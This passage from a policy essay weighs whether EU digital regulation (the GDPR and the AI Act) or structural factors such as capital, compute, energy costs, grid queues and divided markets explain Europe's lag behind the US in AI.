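On the OECD's figures for 2025, the American total was 12.3 times the EU total. By the same calculation, EU firms would have received an extra $5.6 billion, which would have lowered the ratio to about 9.1 and closed about 3% of the $178 billion gap.

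This assumes that a 26.1% fall in the number of deals means a 26.1% fall in money. *The Constitution of Innovation*, a November 2025 manifesto by Garicano, Holmström and Petit, also describes the result as a 26% fall in investment, although the published figure counts deals. The two can differ a lot. In the 2025 study, the number of deals led by US investors fell by 20.63%, but the money invested in them fell by only 13.15%. In the first version of the original study, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman found 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money in the average deal. Together, these figures imply that about half the money disappeared, though that version covered only the first four months after GDPR took effect.

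| Assumed fall in European AI investment | Ratio if it starts at 6 | Ratio if it starts at 12.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.15% (money in US-led deals, 2025 study) | 5.2 | 10.7 |
| 26.1% (number of deals, 2021 study) | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 31% (number of deals, data-related ventures) | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| About 50% (2018 version, deals and money combined) | 3.0 | 6.1 |

Every row also rests on the assumptions that an effect from 2018 and 2019 was equally strong in 2025 and that AI firms suffered as much as other start-ups. The true effect could be smaller, because American investors' retreat eased, or larger, because a start-up that never got funding in 2018 could not become a large AI company by 2025. But even in the most pessimistic row, American AI firms have three times as much money as European ones if the ratio starts at 6, and about six times as much if it starts at 12.3.

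### The AI tutor and the bank teller

Silicon Continent's criticism of the AI Act is harsher than its criticism of the GDPR. In *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act* (October 2024), Pieter Garicano imagines a start-up that has built an AI tutor. Because education is a high-risk area, he writes, the company must set up systems for managing risk and quality, document the product, log its activity, allow for human oversight and monitor it after release. He also lists an outside assessment with a certificate, a study of the tutor's impact on fundamental rights, and an authorised representative in the EU. A mistake could cost €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher.

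Much of this list is accurate, but the Act as adopted in 2024 is milder in several places. It treats educational systems as high-risk only if they decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess the level of education they should receive or watch for cheating in tests. A tutor that grades pupils and adjusts its lessons accordingly would probably qualify, while one that only explains algebra might not. Providers of educational systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The duty to study the impact on fundamental rights falls on certain users of the system, such as state schools, rather than on the start-up that built it. Only providers based outside the EU need an authorised representative.

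Pieter Garicano's other example is an AI bank teller that needs two people to supervise it if it uses real-time biometric information. The actual rule is narrower, requiring two people to confirm a match only when a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by picking a face out of a crowd. The Act excludes systems that only check whether customers are who they claim to be, which is what a bank would normally want, so most AI bank tellers would not need two supervisors.

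His point about enforcement is stronger. He counts more than 55 organisations with a role in applying the Act, most of them national, and doubts that all of them can hire people who understand AI. A start-up selling an educational or medical product across Europe may have to deal with many of them. Luis Garicano sees the same problem of fixed costs and uneven enforcement in the GDPR.

Nobody can yet measure what full compliance would cost the tutor company, because the July 2026 amendments delayed these duties until December 2027. Earlier figures are forecasts. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with Nagrath's employer, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, which had helped prepare the Commission study behind the estimate, replied that the Center had misread the study.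 Its figure of 17% in added costs applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies not already doing any of the required work, so most AI spending would not face that cost.

The CEPS reply gave good reason to reject the €31 billion figure, but it didn't show that the Act would be cheap for a small company whose only product is high-risk. Pieter Garicano himself wrote in 2024 that many of the complaints AI companies made about Europe were about laws other than the Act. Meta blamed data protection law for holding back new models, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act.

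### What Garicano would change

In his essay, Luis Garicano proposes changing the GDPR rather than abolishing it. He would loosen the limits on how much data companies may use, and for what purposes, when they can protect privacy in other ways, such as encryption. He would also put enforcement in Brussels, give start-ups and researchers lighter rules, and require regular reviews of the law's economic effects.

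*The Constitution of Innovation*, which he wrote with the economist Bengt Holmström and the legal scholar Nicolas Petit, makes the much broader argument that the EU has taken on too many goals and neglected its original one, a common market. It cites an IMF analysis in which the remaining barriers inside Europe are equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. The Commission's cases against governments that break EU law are down 75% from a decade ago.

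Garicano and colleagues want the EU to concentrate on the free movement of goods, services, capital and workers. They argue that a product that is legal in Lisbon should be legal in Berlin, and that a company facing an illegal barrier should get a quick ruling at European level. They also call for simpler bankruptcy, more flexible labour law and deeper financial markets.

Bradford blames most of the same problems, so the two sides agree on much of what Europe should fix. They differ mainly on whether digital regulation is also a problem, and the manifesto offers little evidence that it is. For the GDPR it relies on the 26% figure, and for the AI Act on the argument that Europe is regulating an industry it has barely begun to build.

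Garicano is also pessimistic about what deregulation could achieve. With the investor Jesús Saa-Requejo, he argues in *The smart second mover* that Europe has lost the race to build the best models and should not spend heavily trying to catch up. They attribute this loss partly to regulation, but also to the lack of an established technology industry, energy that costs two to three times as much as in America, slow planning, and labour laws that make failure expensive. They think Europe should instead become very good at using AI in industries where it is already strong, such as cars, machinery and medicines.

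Garicano and Saa-Requejo would remove some of the AI Act's high-risk rules and the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. They would also require model providers to make it easy for customers to switch to a competitor and take their data with them, so that American companies could not capture all the profits. They point to an EU law that made banks open their systems to other companies, which they credit with creating a competitive financial technology industry.

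With this strategy, Garicano's case against the rules is now mainly about the use of AI, which becomes the most important measure of the lag and is the one on which Europe is closest to the United States. The high rate of chatbot use among European adults is not strong evidence against him, because the AI Act puts few duties on ordinary chatbots. A better test would be whether European hospitals, banks and schools adopt high-risk systems more slowly than American ones after December 2027.

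## The case for capital, compute, energy and divided markets

Bertin Martens, an economist at Bruegel, also thinks Europe should stop trying to match the best American models, but mainly for reasons that have little to do with regulation. He argues in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* (2024) that European AI start-ups lack huge data centres, large investors and established businesses through which to sell their models.

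### Public supercomputers and private data centres

The EU has tried to relieve its shortage of compute by opening EuroHPC, a network of public supercomputers, to AI start-ups. Martens thinks these are the wrong machines because they were designed for scientific research, which often needs very precise arithmetic. Training a large AI model takes less precision but many thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange data. A start-up that trained a model on a public machine would also need computing power every day to answer its customers' questions, and the network's rules left it unclear whether the network would provide it.

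Martens also thinks Europe can't afford to match the largest American companies. Meta's most advanced computing centre reportedly had 600,000 AI chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $18 billion, more than twice EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027. He multiplied the $18 billion by nine, the number of EuroHPC supercomputers, and assumed that chips go out of date in less than a year, which gave a bill of $162 billion a year.

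This figure is much too high. Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU plans for AI (giga)factories*, a CEPS paper, describe the 600,000 chips as Meta's target for all its infrastructure, so Martens priced nine times Meta's entire infrastructure instead of nine data centres. But American spending has since grown so fast that one company is approaching his total. Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm (2026), in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, put Meta's spending on chips this year at $125 billion, more than the $114 billion that Germany spends on defence. They give no source for either number.

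The EU's public plans are far smaller. The EU has put €10 billion into "AI factories", mostly upgraded supercomputer sites, according to CEPS's *The EU’s (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025). In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven larger "gigafactories", as Social Europe's *Europe’s AI revolution runs on public infrastructure* reports.

| | Advanced AI chips | Spending |
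|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | About 57,000 at the first 13 sites | €10 billion |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | About 100,000 per site | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private |
| Meta | 1.3 million planned by the end of 2025 | About $125 billion in 2026 alone |

The table leaves out private data centres in Europe, which Kyosovska and Renda think may matter more than the public ones. American companies own many of the private centres. They control nearly 70% of the European cloud market, according to Yu's *The AI race is becoming a race to power* (2026).

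Compute alone doesn't put a company at the frontier, however. Garicano and Grimm point out that Meta still hadn't caught up in June 2026, despite its chips and pay offers of more than $100 million to individual researchers. A shortage of money and chips therefore can't be the whole reason that European companies aren't at the frontier.

### Why a model needs a business around it

Google can earn back the cost of training a new model by putting it into its search engine, Microsoft by putting it into its office software and Meta by putting it into its advertising system. A European start-up would have no comparable way to do so, even with free use of a supercomputer. Martens therefore expects it to end up working with an American company, and recommends that Europe concentrate on smaller, specialised models that cost much less to build.

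Revenue figures support him. According to Garicano and Grimm, the revenue that the French developer Mistral reported early in 2026 was less than 1% of Anthropic's in June. Comparing different months exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic was growing very quickly, but the gap would be enormous in any month. Garicano and Grimm expect such a gap when a slightly better model can determine who wins a lawsuit or a trade. Customers then pay for the best model, and the second-best developer earns too little to build the next model.

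Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that any lead at the frontier is temporary because competitors can learn from each other's models. If so, Europe loses less by reaching the frontier late.

Balland and Renda (2023), in *Forge ahead or fall behind*, another CEPS paper, attribute Europe's lack of these businesses partly to the lack of a unified digital market. American platforms could reach a huge number of users at home. Those users produced data, the data improved the platforms' AI systems, and better systems attracted more users. The profits and data centres from that period then gave the same companies an advantage in building chatbots. The Hungarian social network iWiW started almost two years before Facebook and signed up nearly every internet user in the country, about 4 million people,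 but collapsed after Facebook arrived.

This explains how a lag can persist for decades, but iWiW is only one case. Facebook also beat MySpace, a slightly older rival with the same large American home market, so market size alone did not guarantee survival.

Balland and Renda's data on cities show that in 2023, leading AI start-ups in Paris had raised about as much as those in Boston, and more than those in Seattle or Chicago. Silicon Valley accounted for most of the gap between Europe and the United States. Seattle and Chicago have American privacy law, pension funds and bankruptcy courts, so none of these is enough to produce a Silicon Valley.

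### The comparison with China

Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (March 2026) went further than Martens, claiming there is "no convincing evidence" that protecting fundamental rights explains Europe's weak AI industry. Europe's share of global research spending in high technology fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, while America's slipped from 55% to 53%. European companies were investing in cars and other mid-technology industries instead. Because this happened before the GDPR, it supports Bradford's argument about timing.

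Bruegel also points to China, where AI companies face strict censorship, limits on sending data abroad and frequent new decrees. Yet Chinese developers were only about two months behind American ones, by an estimate Bruegel cites. They did this with much less private AI investment, which between 2013 and 2024 came to $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and about $50 billion in the EU.

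The comparison shows that a strong AI industry can develop under heavy regulation, though Europe's particular rules could still be holding its companies back. China's government also blocked Google and Facebook, which left a vast home market to Chinese companies, while European start-ups had to compete with both. The investment figures weaken the claim that capital alone explains Europe's lag, since China came close to the frontier with a quarter of America's private investment.

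Martens gives regulation more weight. He cites the GDPR studies as evidence that the law reduced investment, and thinks uncertainty about the AI Act adds to the problems start-ups already face.

### Why the money runs out in later rounds

Start-ups raise money in rounds that get larger as they grow. A late round can exceed €250 million, with single investors often putting in €50 million or more, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *One fund to scale them all*. Venture funds spread their money over many companies to limit their losses, so a €200 million fund can't sensibly put €50 million into one. Most European funds are too small for such rounds. European investors therefore supply 78% of the money in the earliest rounds but only 50% in later ones.

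European venture funds are small partly because of who invests in them. *Exploring the investor landscape for venture capital* (Banu, Derin and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank analysis, puts the total size of venture funds at about €930 billion in the United States and €150 billion in the EU. Pension funds and foundations are the main institutional investors in American funds. In the EU, public bodies make up about a third of investors, compared with 4% in the United States.

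American reforms in the 1970s relaxed investment rules so that pension managers could hold some risky assets as part of a mixed portfolio. European occupational pension funds still face tighter limits. Many European countries also pay pensions mainly out of current workers' contributions, which leaves no large pool of savings to invest. A January 2026 report on the French Treasury's website recommends adding funded pensions to these systems and cites Sweden as a successful example.

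The shortage may extend beyond late rounds, since the Banque de France finds a gap at every stage. It counts €89 billion of venture investment in the EU between 2014 and 2023, against more than €1,000 billion in the United States. That ratio, over 11 to 1, is close to the 12 to 1 in the OECD's figures for AI in 2025. On this measure, Europe seems to lag about as far in AI investment as in venture capital generally, which leaves little for AI-specific laws to explain. Banu and colleagues, who classify investments by where the fund is based, get an overall ratio of only about six to one, which would leave more for those laws to explain.

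Capital can cross borders, so Europe's lack of it needs explaining. Between 2015 and 2025, EU venture funds put more than half of their money into companies outside the EU, while American funds invested only about 20% of theirs abroad. EU funds would have less reason to invest elsewhere if Europe had many promising companies that lacked only money. Banu and colleagues think barriers within the single market leave too few companies that can grow large, which would make the lack of capital partly a result of divided markets.

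A local shortage of capital can still hurt Europe even when its companies raise money abroad, because some of them then move there.

### Expensive power and long queues

Large industrial customers in the EU paid an average of €151 per megawatt-hour for electricity in the first half of 2025, while American industry paid €74, according to *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. EU prices were 58% higher than American ones in 2015 and 104% higher in 2025. The IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* also puts EU prices for energy-intensive industry at about twice the American level and roughly 50% above China's.

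How much does this matter for AI? A site with 100,000 advanced chips draws more than 200 megawatts, according to Interface's *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the think tank's Maria Nowicka. If it ran at that level all year, the difference in price would cost

200 MW × 8,760 hours × (€151 − €74) ≈ €135 million a year.

The chips alone would cost about $3 billion at Martens's price of $30,000 each. The extra electricity cost is therefore roughly 5% of the chips' price every year. That could decide where a company builds, but it can't explain why America has around 15 times as much compute.

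Waiting for a grid connection is probably a bigger problem. Hajdari (2026), reporting on Nowicka's study in *Europe is hungry for AI data centres*, writes that new data centres in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years on average, and up to 13 in the most crowded places. Ireland has effectively stopped new data centres in Dublin until 2028, and the Netherlands and Frankfurt have effectively banned new connections until at least 2030. Chips will go through several generations in that time. We would need comparable waiting times for Virginia and Texas to say how much of the compute gap this explains.

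Companies can avoid some of these problems by building elsewhere, because training doesn't have to happen near users. Mistral is investing €1.2 billion in a site in Sweden, where industrial electricity costs €85 per megawatt-hour, about the same as in New York. Kyosovska and Renda find that, among the EU's public sites, only those in Sweden and, to some extent, Finland have electricity prices comparable to those of selected AI hubs in the United States and China.

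Energy prices explain even less about where people start AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where industrial electricity costs €176 per megawatt-hour, more than in Italy and nearly as much as in Germany. They can build data centres in Texas, where electricity costs €57, and a founder in Milan can also rent computing power from a distant data centre. Expensive energy is a plausible reason for Europe's small share of the world's compute, but it does little to explain why Europe has few AI developers.

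### One privacy law or 27?

A start-up that expands from Spain to Germany may have to learn new tax, employment and company law before it makes its first sale there. Like the cost of GDPR compliance, this burdens small companies most. Investors face national differences too. Banu and colleagues find that investors in EU venture funds rarely invest together across borders, except through links with Luxembourg, where a large public investment fund is based. Banu and colleagues favour a "28th regime", an optional set of company rules that would be the same throughout the EU.

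Digital regulation could reduce this fragmentation or make it worse. Bradford argues that without a single EU privacy law, there would be 27 national ones. Luis Garicano replies that the GDPR still leaves 15 areas to member states. Draghi counted about 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Let *f* be the cost of complying with one country's older, lighter privacy law, *F* the cost of complying with the GDPR once, and *d* the cost of handling the differences in each additional country. A company selling in *n* countries used to pay *n* × *f* and now pays *F* + (*n* − 1) × *d*. Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is €10,000, *F* is €30,000 and *d* is €5,000.

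| Countries | Separate national laws | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €30,000 |
| 5 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| 27 | €270,000 | €160,000 |

With these numbers, a company that sells only in its home country pays three times as much and gains nothing, while one that sells everywhere saves €110,000. So Bradford could be right about companies that expand widely, and Garicano about those just starting out. If *d* rose to €10,000, the GDPR would cost more no matter how far the company expanded.

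We can't infer the size of *d* from Draghi's count of regulators, because a company selling office software may never deal with most of them. AI itself provides better evidence. Developers wanted to train models on public social media posts, and the 27 national data protection authorities disagreed about whether the GDPR allowed it. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), also by Martens, attributes a delay of nearly a year in the European release of several advanced models to these disagreements. He blames uncertainty caused by divided authority, not the cost of complying. The GDPR amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would settle the question by allowing such training under conditions, including a right to opt out.

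That delay mostly affected large American developers and their European users. It shows that a shared law can leave the market divided, but it's weaker evidence that the division kept European developers from catching up.

### Regulation as an investment risk

A company can't move a data centre once it has built one. A government that welcomed the project can later raise taxes or change the rules, and the owner has little choice but to accept. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It can stop a company from investing even if today's rules are acceptable.

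Garicano and Grimm write that American companies are reluctant to build their largest data centres in Europe partly because they fear new fines, heavy taxes and changes to copyright rules after they have committed the money. They also interviewed several European data-centre operators, all of whom said that nobody would build at scale in Europe without subsidies. Garicano and Grimm attribute this partly to high power prices and population density, and add that commercial providers are already building smaller sites in Scandinavia and Iberia.

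The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The essay doesn't explain how its authors learned what American companies fear, and data-centre operators would benefit from subsidies. Google's planned data centres in Germany suggest that political risk doesn't deter every large investment.

OpenAI has publicly given a similar explanation. In April 2026 it paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project due to start with 8,000 chips, and said it would proceed when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that the regulatory complaint concerned copyright rules for AI. But Britain is outside the EU. OpenAI had also decided not to expand its main site in Texas, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project*, so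 it may simply have wanted to save money.

If fear of regulation does deter investors, adding the effects of regulation to those of scarce capital counts some losses twice. When the GDPR leads an American investor to turn down a French start-up, the missing money can appear as a cost of regulation in a study of privacy law and as a shortage of capital in a study of finance. If Google decides not to build a data centre in Spain for fear of fines, the loss can likewise be counted both as an effect of regulation and as missing compute.

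Laws other than digital regulation also affect the structural causes. Garicano and Grimm point out that national governments control labour markets, taxes, building permits and energy policy. They argue that Germany could lower its electricity prices by restarting nuclear plants, and that the Netherlands could loosen the planning laws that are slowing the expansion of ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. Neither change would require the EU to amend the GDPR or the AI Act, and repealing both laws would not connect data centres in Frankfurt to the grid.
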